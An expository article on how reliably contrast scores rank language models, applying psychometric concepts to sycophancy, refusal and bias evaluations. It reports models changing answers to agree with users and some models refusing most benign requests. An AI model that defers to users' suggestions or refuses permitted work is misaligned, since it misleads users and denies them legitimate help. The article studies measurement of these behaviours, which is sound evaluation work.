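# The reliability of contrast scores when comparing language models

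## Contrast scores and what it means for them to be reliable

A contrast score is the difference between a language model's results on two versions of the same test. Researchers use these scores to measure behaviours that a single question cannot show, such as whether a model changes its answers to match a user's opinion, refuses dangerous requests but not harmless ones, or treats people differently by name or group. The differences are often large, but that does not guarantee that they rank models reliably enough for a buyer or regulator to say one model has more of the behaviour than another. Psychologists had the same problem with human test-takers, and the concepts for dealing with it come from psychometrics, the statistics of tests.

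Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, first with a plain request for the right answer and then with a student's suggestion added, such as "Is it C?". On one question whose correct answer was B, GPT-4.1-nano gave C a probability of 20.7% after the plain request and 98.9% after the student suggested C. Evaluators call this kind of rise, averaged over many questions, the model's sycophancy. When the student mentioned a wrong answer, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

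Each version of the prompt is a *condition*, and each question is an *item*, usually asked in both conditions. A model's average result in one condition is its *level score*. The contrast score is one level score minus the other:

contrast score = level score with the opinion − level score without it

The set of models under comparison is the *panel*.

Refusal can also be scored as a contrast, because a well-calibrated model declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones ("kill a Python process"), then made minimal edits to turn them into 200 unsafe counterparts ("kill a person"). In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) subtracted each model's refusal rate for protein-design requests with benign targets from its rate for those with dual-use targets, such as toxins and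 proteins from regulated pathogens. The result is Youden's J, which runs from −1 to 1. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses d′, a measure from signal detection theory that transforms the two refusal rates before taking the difference.

Audits of social bias keep the text the same and change the name or group in it. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ten bias instruments run on ten frontier models. In one instrument, Discrim-Eval, the model makes a yes-or-no decision about the same case under a male name and a female name. Tests of framing effects describe the same choice as a gain or as a loss, for example as a treatment that saves 200 of 600 patients or one under which 400 of the 600 die. Neither description is a neutral baseline, and some sycophancy measures also lack one.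 *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), for example, compares a model's agreement under positive linguistic pressure with its agreement under negative pressure.

### Why evaluators subtract

A level score mixes the behaviour of interest with everything else that affects the answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, once neutrally ("Is Luna the better choice?") and once with a tag inviting agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 95% of the tagged questions, but it also agreed with 91% of the neutral ones, so the tag explains little of its agreement. Its contrast score, the difference between the two rates, is 4 points. MythoMax, an older open model, agreed with about 88% of the tagged questions but only 56% of the neutral ones, a contrast of 32 points. Ranking the two by level score would make GPT-3.5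 Turbo the more sycophantic, even though the tag raised its agreement far less.

Models also change their answers when the user hasn't objected. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) includes a control condition in which the whole conversation is repeated without the user's objection and the model is still asked for a second answer. Under that control, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers to some arithmetic problems. A raw count of changed answers would have included all of these as effects of social pressure.

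The argument is at least as strong for refusal. A model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on XSTest's safe prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all the prompts in RefusalBench. A third of those prompts are benign, so the model must have refused at least 85% of the benign ones, and its J cannot exceed 0.15. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal. Evaluators also can't infer how often a model complies with harmful prompts from how often it refuses benign ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found a correlation of −0.03 between the two rates across 21 open-weight models.

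So there are good reasons to subtract. The trouble is that subtraction also changes the statistical properties of the score.

### True score, error and reliability

Suppose an evaluator could repeat a test without limit. The average of all the results would be the model's *true score*, T. Any single result, X, misses it by some *measurement error*, E:

X = T + E

Despite its name, a "true score" can be inaccurate, because it includes any flaw that recurs in every repetition, such as a misleading phrase in every prompt. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a repetition. Running the same items again varies only the model's sampled answers. Drawing new items also varies the questions, and using new wordings or new judges adds further variation.

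Classical test theory, the oldest branch of psychometrics, treats the error as averaging zero and as unrelated to the true score. The variances across the panel then add up, and *reliability* is the share that comes from real differences between models:

reliability = variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of E)

It runs from 0, where the observed differences are all noise, to 1, where there is no noise. Say the true contrast scores of a panel have a standard deviation of 4 points (the *between-model spread*) and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The variances are 16 and 9, and the reliability is 16/25, or 0.64. Its square root, 0.8, is the correlation between observed and true scores. If the error stays at 3 points and only the panel changes, the reliability changes a great deal:

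| Between-model spread (points) | Standard deviation of error (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4/13 = 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| 9 | 3 | 81/90 = 0.90 |

### Estimating reliability

Evaluators can't observe true scores, so they estimate reliability from the agreement between two or more sets of observed scores. For *split-half reliability*, they divide the items into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores across models. For a contrast score, they keep both conditions of each item in the same half and calculate the difference between conditions separately for each half.

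A half-test is noisier than the whole test, so the raw correlation r is too low. The *Spearman-Brown correction* adjusts it to full length:

reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

The correction raises a correlation of 0.40 between halves to 0.57. Guey and colleagues report the same corrected figure for WinoBias, a test of how models resolve gendered pronouns and the most reliable of their ten instruments. If a test has reliability ρ, a test K times as long has reliability Kρ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ), provided the added items are of the same kind. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a 50-item benchmark with reliability 0.80, which would reach 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200. The correction can give impossible values when the halves are negatively correlated. For Discrim-Eval, it changed a raw correlation of −0.49 to −1.89, although no correlation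 can be below −1. Guey and colleagues sensibly interpret this result as the absence of a usable signal.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) estimates the same share of variance directly, usually from repeated sessions. In one common form, it is:

ICC = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + error variance + variance between sessions)

The last term captures shifts that all models share. If every model became 5 points more agreeable between two sessions, this ICC would fall even though the ranking had not changed. Other forms leave that term out, and some describe a single item rather than the whole test, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless its form is stated. Guey and colleagues found single-item values of at most 0.12. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average over 12 items with a single-item value of 0.12 would have a reliability of 0.62.

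### Two meanings of "reliable"

Experimenters call an effect reliable when it appears every time, while test designers call a score reliable when it ranks people, or models, in the same order every time. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed that an effect can be reliable in the first sense but not the second. They gave students well-established laboratory tasks in two sessions about three weeks apart. In one task, 40 participants looked at large letters built out of small ones. People respond faster to the large letter than to the small ones, and this difference was robust and of similar size in both sessions. However, its intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0, meaning that which participants showed a larger difference in the first session did not predict which would in the second.

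A less extreme result from the same work comes from the flanker task, in which participants report the direction of a central arrow while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. The contrast is the extra time they need when the surrounding arrows point the opposite way. In the first study, response times in the two conditions had ICCs of 0.74 and 0.66, and the contrast had an ICC of 0.40. The estimates are rough (the interval for the contrast runs from 0.12 to 0.61), and a second study found a smaller drop, from 0.69 and 0.62 to 0.57. A contrast can also be more reliable than its two conditions. For error rates in the second study, the flanker contrast had an ICC of 0.72, while the conditions had ICCs of 0.37 and 0.58. The algebra of differences explains both outcomes, because the reliability of a contrast depends on how strongly the two conditions correlate and how much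 each of them varies.

The two meanings conflict because variation between individuals has opposite effects on them. A t-test divides the average effect by its standard error, which grows with the differences between individuals, while reliability has those differences in the numerator. If the user's opinion raised agreement by exactly 20 points in every model of a panel, the experiment would replicate well, but the reliability of the contrast would be zero because any observed ranking of the models would be noise.

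Results on language models show both kinds of reliability, but not always together. When the user in Parikh's study announced a settled preference ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose in 105 of 106 models, by 24 points on average. That is a very consistent effect, but the count alone is no evidence that a ranking of models by the size of the rise would be reproducible. The "right?" tag did not shift agreement in a common direction, with 35 models agreeing significantly less and 8 significantly more. Yet when Parikh collected the data again for 91 models, the original and repeat rankings by the tag's effect correlated at 0.93, only slightly below the 0.96 for the neutral level score.

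So a contrast score can rank models stably. But that panel was unusually varied, with effects from −42 to +32 points. The second round also reused the same 20 decisions, so the 0.93 accounts for noise in the models' answers but not for chance in which decisions were included.

### Precision and validity

Evaluators often attach an error bar to each model's score and leave it at that. The relevant quantity is the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a model's observed score and its true score:

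standard error of measurement = standard deviation of X × √(1 − reliability)

In the example above, with an observed standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.64, the standard error of measurement is 3 points, which is the standard deviation of the error. It would still be 3 points in a panel of near-identical models, where the reliability would be close to zero. A small standard error is useful for ranking models only if it is small compared with the differences between them. In the first flanker study, the contrast had the smallest standard error of measurement, 15 milliseconds against 24 and 32 for its two conditions, but also the lowest reliability.

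Reliability therefore depends on both the test and the panel of models. Marked Personas, for example, is a test based on descriptions of people that the models write. When Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models to the panel, the same test's reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71. This evidence is suggestive rather than firm, because their item banks are small and the interval around the first figure runs from −0.20 to 0.97. But the rise is in the direction the formula predicts, and it means that a good reliability figure from a mixed panel does not apply to a choice between three current frontier models.

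A score is *valid* if it measures what it is named for. A reliable score can still be invalid, just as a thermometer can consistently read two degrees too high. Parikh found a similar problem among the more sycophantic models on the panel. These models agreed more under the tag, but when the permitted answers were A and B instead of "yes" and "no", the effect shrank from +32 to +4 points for MythoMax and from +24 to +6 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Much of the apparent deference was a habit of saying "yes" that the tag strengthened. Subtraction removes such a habit only if it is constant across conditions. Because this one varied with the condition, it still affected the score, and repeating the test would never reveal it.

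Arvin's study includes a check that bears on validity. GPT-4.1-nano changed its answer in about 22% of cases, and in 19% it moved to an option the student had mentioned. If the extra text had only confused the model, the changes should have been spread more evenly across the options.

### What unreliability does to correlations

Noise in two scores weakens the correlation between them. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904, and the result is the *attenuation formula*:

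observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

If two sycophancy tests have a true correlation of 0.80 and reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, the expected observed correlation is 0.80 × √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.80 × 0.48 = 0.38. Even two tests of the same trait would correlate at only 0.40 if each had a reliability of 0.40. If the reliabilities are unknown, a low correlation between two benchmarks may mean that they measure different things or that they measure the same thing unreliably.

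Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. Hedge and colleagues did so for the time and error contrasts of the flanker task, which raised the correlation from an observed 0.29 to an estimated 0.50. They offer such figures as illustrations and not as a basis for inference, because the corrected value is subject to the uncertainty in all three estimates used to calculate it. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which is not true of two contrasts that subtract the same neutral condition. If a model happens to agree unusually often on the neutral questions, both of its contrast scores drop, and this shared error inflates the correlation between them.

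## Why the difference between two reliable scores can be unreliable

A model that often agrees with neutral questions usually also agrees often once the user has stated an opinion. The two level scores therefore rank a panel of models in much the same order, and most of the variation that makes each score reliable is shared. Subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation, as intended, but leaves the measurement errors that differ between conditions. The contrast score can therefore contain little true variation and the noise of both measurements.

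### Deriving the reliability of a difference

Let X₁ be a model's score in the neutral condition and X₂ its score with the opinion added. Each is a true score plus an error, so the contrast D is:

D = X₂ − X₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (E₂ − E₁)

The first bracket is the model's true contrast and the second is the error in it. The variance of any difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For the true scores:

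variance of true contrast = var(T₁) + var(T₂) − 2 × cov(T₁, T₂)

If the models that score high in one condition also score high in the other, the covariance is large and cancels most of the two variances. If the opinion raised every model's true score by the same amount, the covariance would cancel them completely.

The same rule applies to the errors, but classical test theory treats the errors in the two conditions as independent. Their covariance is then zero and nothing cancels:

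variance of error = var(E₁) + var(E₂)

The minus sign in the contrast doesn't help, because an error of −2 points is as likely as an error of +2.

To use this, an evaluator has to express it in quantities that can be estimated from data. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the observed scores across the panel, ρ₁ and ρ₂ their reliabilities, and r the correlation between the two conditions. By the definition of reliability, the true variance in each condition is ρs². With independent errors, the observed scores covary only because the true scores do, so the covariance is r × s₁ × s₂. This gives the general formula:

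reliability of D = (ρ₁s₁² + ρ₂s₂² − 2rs₁s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

If the scores vary equally in both conditions, the standard deviations drop out:

reliability of D = (mean of ρ₁ and ρ₂ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

For two conditions with a mean reliability of 0.90, the short formula gives these values:

| Correlation between conditions | Reliability of the contrast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 |
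| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0 |

Neither formula includes the average size of the contrast. With the same spread and errors, a contrast that averages 30 points ranks models no better than one that averages 3.

It is tempting to read the table as a guide to what a better test would achieve: keep the correlation where it is, raise the reliability, and see how much the contrast improves. In 1996 Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, pointed out the mistake. Noise weakens the observed correlation, so a less noisy test raises r along with the reliabilities. What stays fixed is the correlation between the true scores, c. For two equally reliable conditions with equal spread, the attenuation formula turns r into ρc, and the result is:

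reliability of D = ρ(1 − c) ÷ (1 − ρc)

In their example, the correlation between true scores on the two tests is only 0.20, and raising the reliability of both tests from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the difference from about 0.25 to about 0.70. If that correlation were 0.98, the same improvement would raise the reliability of the difference from 0.01 to 0.06.

### A worked example with 20 models

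Suppose an evaluator gives 20 models 400 yes-or-no questions in each condition. On average, the models agree with 66% of the neutral questions and 74% of those that include the user's opinion, so the mean contrast is 8 points. Across models, the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in each condition, but the true contrasts have a standard deviation of only 2 points, so stating the opinion raises nearly every model's agreement by between 4 and 12 points.

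An answer that is "yes" with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over 400 independent answers divides that by 400. With rates near 70%, the error variance in each condition is:

0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400 = 0.000525

Its square root is 0.023, or 2.3 points. A spread of 10 points corresponds to a true variance of 0.10² = 0.01, so:

reliability of a level score = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.000525) = 0.95

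The contrast has a true variance of 0.02² = 0.0004 and carries the errors of both conditions:

reliability of the contrast = 0.0004 ÷ (0.0004 + 2 × 0.000525) = 0.28

In this panel, the true scores of the two conditions correlate at 0.98 and the observed scores at 0.931. The short formula therefore also gives (0.950 − 0.931) ÷ (1 − 0.931) = 0.28.

The average effect is nevertheless clear. The observed contrasts have a standard deviation of √0.00145, or 3.8 points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 0.85 points for the mean, so the mean contrast of 8 points is 9.4 standard errors from zero.

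The ranking of models by contrast score, however, is unreliable. If the evaluator reran the whole test, the new contrasts would correlate with the old ones at about 0.28. The published contrasts would typically range from about 1 point for the least affected model to 15 for the most affected, while the true values range from about 4 to 12. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, two models picked at random have a 93% chance of appearing in the right order by level score but only a 68% chance by contrast score, compared with 50% by guessing.

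Adding items raises the reliability of the contrast slowly, and with 1,000 per condition it is still only 0.49. To reach 0.80, the error variance of the contrast has to fall to a quarter of the true variance, or 0.0001, which takes 2 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0001 = 4,200 items per condition. With that many items, the level scores would have a reliability of 0.995. This calculation treats the errors as independent, but asking the same items in both conditions can cancel some of them. Adding models similar to those already in the panel wouldn't raise the reliability, although it would estimate the average effect more precisely.

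### How reliable the level scores of models can be

Researchers have measured level reliabilities around 0.95. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging and adding unrequested detail. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Most of the items were statements that the model rated on a five-point scale. From these, Contreras kept 100 that fell into five groups and averaged each group into a score: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

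The reliability of the five scores, measured by Cronbach's alpha, ranged from 0.930, for a scale of only 10 items, to 0.974. Alpha estimates reliability from how strongly the items of a scale correlate, and it is close to the average of all split-half values. Scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more.

Some of this precision comes from the design. Contreras chose the 100 items because they varied together across these same models, which raises alpha, and the repeated runs reused the same items. When the questionnaire presented the same tendencies as short scenarios with four options, the order of the models was unrelated to their order on the rating items (the average correlation was −0.07). The scores also barely correlate with behaviour. Across the five scales, the average correlation between a model's description of itself and ratings by 151 people who read its answers was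 0.09, and for guardedness it was −0.14. The study is good evidence that models can differ stably in a level score, but it also shows that a stable score may not be valid.

The reliability of a contrast between two scores depends on how strongly the scores correlate, as well as on how reliable each one is. Suppose an evaluator gave models the same scale twice, once plainly and once after a user had pressed the model for a certain answer, and the scores had a reliability of 0.95 each time. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.50 across models, the contrast would have a reliability of 0.90. Its reliability would fall to 0.75 if the correlation were 0.80, and to 0.29 if it were 0.93. An evaluator who reports the reliability of each set of scores without the correlation between them has not given readers enough to judge the contrast.

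### The reliability paradox

Psychologists have much more data on the reliability of difference scores than evaluators of language models do. In three studies, Hedge and colleagues tested and retested 50, 62 and 42 students on a total of seven classic laboratory tasks. After exclusions, between 40 and 57 students remained for each task. The tests were long by the field's standards. The flanker task, for example, had 240 trials in each condition.

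The other tasks follow the same logic. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and the word may spell a different colour. In the Posner task, an arrow signals where a target will appear but is sometimes wrong. The SNARC task measures whether people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. In the Navon task, people see a large letter made of small letters, which may or may not match it, and report either the large letter or the small ones. The remaining two tasks, go/no-go and stop-signal, measure how well people hold back a response.

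| Response-time contrast | Reliability of the two conditions | Reliability of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Posner cueing | 0.80 and 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Stroop, Study 1 | 0.77 and 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Flanker, Study 1 | 0.74 and 0.66 | 0.40 |
| SNARC | 0.69 and 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Navon, conflict when reporting the small letter | 0.69 and 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Navon, conflict when reporting the large letter | 0.63 and 0.70 | 0 |

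Every contrast in the table is less reliable than both of its conditions, though the size of the difference varies widely. The Posner figure falls to 0.56 without one unusual participant. In the last row, conflict did not significantly slow people down when they reported the large letter, so this was not a robust effect. The general advantage of large letters over small ones is a better illustration, because it was robust and its reliability was also 0, while its two conditions had reliabilities of 0.63 and 0.69.

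The flanker contrast in Study 1 was unreliable mainly because subtraction cancelled most of the true variation between students, rather than because their responses were noisy. Leaving aside shifts that affected everyone, the published figures imply that students differed with a standard deviation of about 40 to 45 milliseconds in each condition but only about 12 in the contrast. Subtraction also cancelled error, but a smaller share of it. If the errors in the two conditions had been independent, the error of the contrast would have been √(24² + 32²), or 40 milliseconds, but it was only 15. Presumably someone who was tired in one session was slow in both conditions, and subtraction cancelled most of that.

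Most of the main measures were about as unreliable when Hedge and colleagues compared trials within a session, so the unreliability wasn't simply due to the students changing over the three weeks between sessions either. The same students could be measured reliably with a questionnaire on impulsive behaviour, which was designed to tell people apart and had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91.

Hedge and colleagues attribute the pattern to how tasks become popular. Experimenters keep the tasks that give a clear effect in every study, and an effect is clearest when everyone shows it to about the same degree. This selects tasks on which people vary little, which makes the scores unreliable for ranking people. They call this the *reliability paradox*, because the same low variation makes the tasks work well as experiments.

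The 20-model example shows the trade-off if only the spread of the true contrasts changes, while the mean stays at 8 points and the test at 400 items per condition:

| Spread of true contrasts (points) | Reliability of the contrast | Mean effect in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 7.0 |
| 6.5 | 0.80 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.4 |

In *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) simulated 10,000 people at a time to separate the effects of measurement error and variation between people. More variation between people raised reliability but shrank the standardised average effect, while more measurement error lowered both. A noisy test is therefore worse both at ranking people and at detecting an average effect.

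They also point out that low reliability affects comparisons between groups as well as between individuals, contrary to a common belief. Variation between groups is also variation between individuals, so noise dilutes it in the same way. If an evaluator compared open-weight with closed models on a contrast with a reliability of 0.28, a true gap of one standard deviation would look about half as large, because the standardised difference is multiplied by the square root of the reliability.

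Finding correlates of a contrast also takes a much larger sample when the contrast is unreliable. By the calculation that Hedge and colleagues use, detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes 29 participants if both measures are perfectly reliable and 84 if both have a reliability of 0.6. If both had a reliability of 0.28, it would take about 410, and few panels have that many language models.

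It is debatable whether "paradox" is the right word. Haaf had earlier reanalysed the Hedge data with Jeffrey Rouder. In *Rethinking the Reliability Paradox*, Haaf looked at how people's effects varied over the course of an experiment and found them surprisingly stable once there were enough trials. On this view, people respond alike, and low reliability is a consequence, a "reliability corollary". The algebra supports Haaf, because if the true contrasts don't vary, there is no ranking to recover, however precise the measurement.

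### Contrasts that are as reliable as their conditions

Two contrasts in the same studies were more reliable than either of their conditions, and both count errors instead of response times. In the Navon task, the extra errors people made when a conflicting large letter surrounded the small one had a reliability of 0.82, against 0.56 and 0.80 for the two conditions. The flanker contrast in Study 2 had a reliability of 0.72, well above that of both its conditions.

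Hedge and colleagues attribute this to a baseline that hardly varies. People rarely make mistakes when nothing conflicts, so subtracting the baseline changes little and the contrast is mostly the error rate in the difficult condition. In the general formula, s₁ is then small and the contrast's reliability is close to ρ₂. The Navon data fit this explanation well, since in the published figures the standard deviation of error rates was about 2 points in the easy condition and more than 9 in the difficult one. One participant with an extreme score in both sessions helped raise the reliability to 0.82, but it was still 0.74 without that person.

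Shared error again contributed to the flanker result, which a flat baseline can't fully explain. If the errors are independent and the two conditions correlate positively, a contrast can be at most as reliable as its more reliable condition, but here the contrast had a reliability of 0.72 and that condition only 0.58. The two conditions had measurement errors of 5.2 and 5.8 points. Independent errors would have given the contrast an error of 7.8 points, but its error was only 3.1. Some students were apparently more careless in one session than in the other, and because this affected both conditions alike, the subtraction removed it. Chance may also have contributed, since the samples were small.

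The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose that models average 98% accuracy when asked plainly, with a true spread of 1 point, and 70% after a user suggests a wrong answer, with a true spread of 10 points. If the true scores correlate at 0.5, the contrast over 400 items has a reliability of 0.94. The contrast gives a stable ranking, but the subtraction adds little, because the true contrast would correlate almost perfectly with accuracy under pressure alone.

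### The dispute over difference scores

Psychometricians argued about difference scores for decades, mostly over how to measure what a student has learned between two tests. Lord (1956), in *The Measurement of Growth*, used an example to show the "marked inadequacies" of subtracting the first score from the last, and derived a regression formula to estimate the true gain instead.

In *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Cronbach and Furby (1970) advised researchers to avoid difference scores in nearly all cases, even corrected ones. They applied this advice to every kind of difference between two variables and gave the Stroop contrast as an example. They concluded that investigators who ask about gains would be "better advised to frame their questions in other ways".

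They objected to low reliability, but they objected more to the link between a raw difference and the error in the first score. A student who was unlucky on the first test will seem to have learned more than they did. In the 20-model example, if a model's neutral score is one standard error (2.3 points) too low, its contrast is 2.3 points too high, which is more than the standard deviation of the true contrasts. The models at the top of a sycophancy ranking will therefore tend to be those whose neutral scores were too low by chance.

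They also questioned why the first score should be subtracted in full. The best weight for a baseline has to be estimated from data, but subtraction fixes it at 1. To find unusual individuals, they preferred to predict the second score from the first and from anything else known beforehand, and then look for people who did much better or worse than predicted. For language models, that means checking whether a model agrees with the user's opinion more often than other models with the same neutral score do.

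Unreliable differences can still be used to estimate average effects. Cronbach and Furby regarded the difference between the two sample means as the best available estimate of the average true change. A test of that average can be powerful even when the difference has zero reliability, as the first row of the table above illustrates. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, treated this as a separate paradox. The abstract of *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989) warns against overemphasizing it, because the power of the test still depends directly on the reliability of the two original scores.

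Objections to Cronbach and Furby's verdict began within a few years, including one from Nesselroade and Cable in 1974. In 1977, Williams and Zimmerman showed how reliable differences can be when the spread of scores changes between the two tests. They argued in 1982 that gain scores in research can be highly reliable. In 1983, Rogosa and Willett used an algebraic argument and a worked example to seek to refute the claim that difference scores are always unreliable, which Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* calls the "standard myth".

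Williams and Zimmerman later explained that the textbook case against difference scores rested largely on tables calculated from the short formula, which requires equal spread in both tests. When two tests are equally reliable, equal spread makes the difference between them least reliable. They saw little reason to expect equal spread after a real intervention, because teaching that works will usually affect students differently and so change the spread. For example, students who all know nothing of a subject at the start have similar scores on the first test and much more varied scores on the second. In one of their examples, the tests have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.90, and the correlation between true scores is 0.50. The difference has a reliability of 0.89 if the less reliable test has a tenth of the spread of the other, compared with 0.55 if the spreads are equal.

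Williams and Zimmerman added that errors on two tests taken close together are probably correlated, and that the usual formula then underestimates the reliability of the difference. Cronbach and Furby had already given separate formulas for independent scores and for "linked" scores, such as two from the same sitting. Both sides therefore accepted much the same mathematics but disagreed about which values were realistic. Williams and Zimmerman concluded only that the formulas leave open the possibility that difference scores are usually reliable.

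Lord (1958), in *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores*, observed that a difference may be quite useful even when its reliability is very low by conventional standards. He proposed judging it by the proportion of correct decisions it leads to about individual students. In the 20-model example, the 68% of pairs ordered correctly is such a proportion. It might be high enough for deciding which models to test further, but hardly for telling a buyer that one model is safer than another.

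Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, questioned whether the traditional idea of reliability is relevant to measuring change. For some purposes it isn't. For example, a developer who wants to know whether one model gives way to users can compare its contrast of 8 points with its standard error of 3.2 points and ignore the other 19 models. But an evaluator who wants to rank the models needs reliability, because a ranking depends on the differences between them.

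### Which premise holds for language models

The case against contrast scores holds only if true contrasts vary little between models compared with the error in them. This is likely when the models are similar, such as current systems from a few developers who use similar training data and similar methods to discourage sycophancy. It is also likely when the change in the prompt affects all models in the same way, such as an instruction that they all follow. Researchers who adopt prompts because they produce the effect in every model they try may have selected for low variation, as happened with the laboratory tasks.

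The defence holds only if the models' true contrasts differ widely. They tend to when the panel mixes old and new or small and large models, when some developers have trained against the behaviour and others have ignored it, or when the prompt moves models in opposite directions. The clearest case is Parikh's "right?" tag, whose effects ranked the models in nearly the same order both times. In the 20-model example, 400 items per condition would be enough for a reliability of 0.80 if the true contrasts had a spread of 6.5 points instead of 2.

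Difference scores can also be more reliable when the spread of scores differs between the two conditions, as it often does for language models when scores in one condition are close to 0% or 100%. Evaluators can accidentally lose this advantage by standardising the scores in each condition before subtracting, because this makes the two spreads equal and so lowers the apparent reliability of the difference. Williams and Zimmerman describe the same problem for school tests.

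Evaluators can check which premise holds by comparing the variance of the observed contrasts with the variance that error alone would produce. In the 20-model example, the observed variance is 14.5 square points. Error accounts for 10.5 of these, and the remaining 4 correspond to a true standard deviation of 2 points. But a variance estimated from only 20 models is very imprecise. Assuming normal distributions and a known error variance, the 95% confidence interval for the total variance runs from 8.4 to 30.9, so the true standard deviation could be anything from 0 to 4.5 points and the reliability anything from 0 to 0.66. With a panel of this size, the evaluator can be sure that user opinions sway the models, but can't tell whether they sway some models more than others.

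## Sources of error in a language model contrast

The calculation for the 20-model panel included only the random error in 400 independent yes-or-no answers. A contrast score also depends on which items the evaluator chose, how they worded the two conditions and, for open-ended answers, who or what graded them. Some of these errors disappear when the evaluator subtracts one condition from the other, others disappear when all models take the same test, and the rest limit how reliable the ranking is.

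### What cancels and what remains

An error that changes a model's score equally in both conditions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. An error that does change the contrast can affect the ranking of models only if it changes some models' contrasts more than others'.

| Source | Cancels in the subtraction | Cancels between models on the same test | Remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |
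| Items | An item attracts more agreement in both conditions | The opinion is more persuasive on this item for every model | The opinion is more persuasive on this item for one model |
| Wording | A template raises agreement in both conditions | A forceful phrase raises every model's contrast | A forceful phrase raises one model's contrast |
| Grader | The grader is lenient in both conditions | The grader is more lenient whenever the user gives an opinion | The grader is more lenient towards one model in one condition |

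Sampling error arises because a language model normally generates text by drawing words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The draws in the two conditions are independent, so the contrast contains sampling error from both. Evaluators can average several answers to each prompt, or set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness, close to zero. Lowering the temperature reduces the random error but can replace it with a fixed error on each item. For example, a model that slightly favours "yes" on an item will output "yes" every time at zero temperature. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

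Wording introduces error just as items do. The quirks of individual items average out because a test usually has hundreds of them, but a test often has only one wording per condition, so that wording's quirks affect the score in full.

The choice of grader matters less when a program can check a multiple-choice letter. Open-ended answers are often judged by another language model, and Messing found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) that the choice of judge was the largest source of variance in a safety benchmark. Some of that variance comes from differences in leniency, which change the level of the scores but not the ranking, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. A judge's preferences are a bigger problem. For example, Kishore notes in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) that language models used as judges tend to favour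 longer texts. If one model writes longer answers when the user has given an opinion, such a judge will misstate that model's contrast every time, and adding more judges with the same preference won't help.

The cancellations in the table also depend on the study design. Item effects cancel within a model's contrast score only if both conditions use the same items, and they cancel in comparisons between models only if every model answers the same items.

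### Pairing the items

Statisticians call the use of the same items in both conditions *pairing*. The earlier calculation treated a model's two responses to an item as independent. If they instead correlate at 0.5 across items, and each has variance v, their covariance is 0.5v. The variance of the difference is then v + v − 2 × 0.5v = v instead of 2v, so pairing halves the error variance here.

In the 20-model example, the error variance of the contrast falls from 0.00105 to 0.000525, and its reliability rises from 0.28 to 0.43 [0.0004 ÷ (0.0004 + 0.000525)]. The number of items needed for a reliability of 0.80 falls from 4,200 to about 2,100 per condition.

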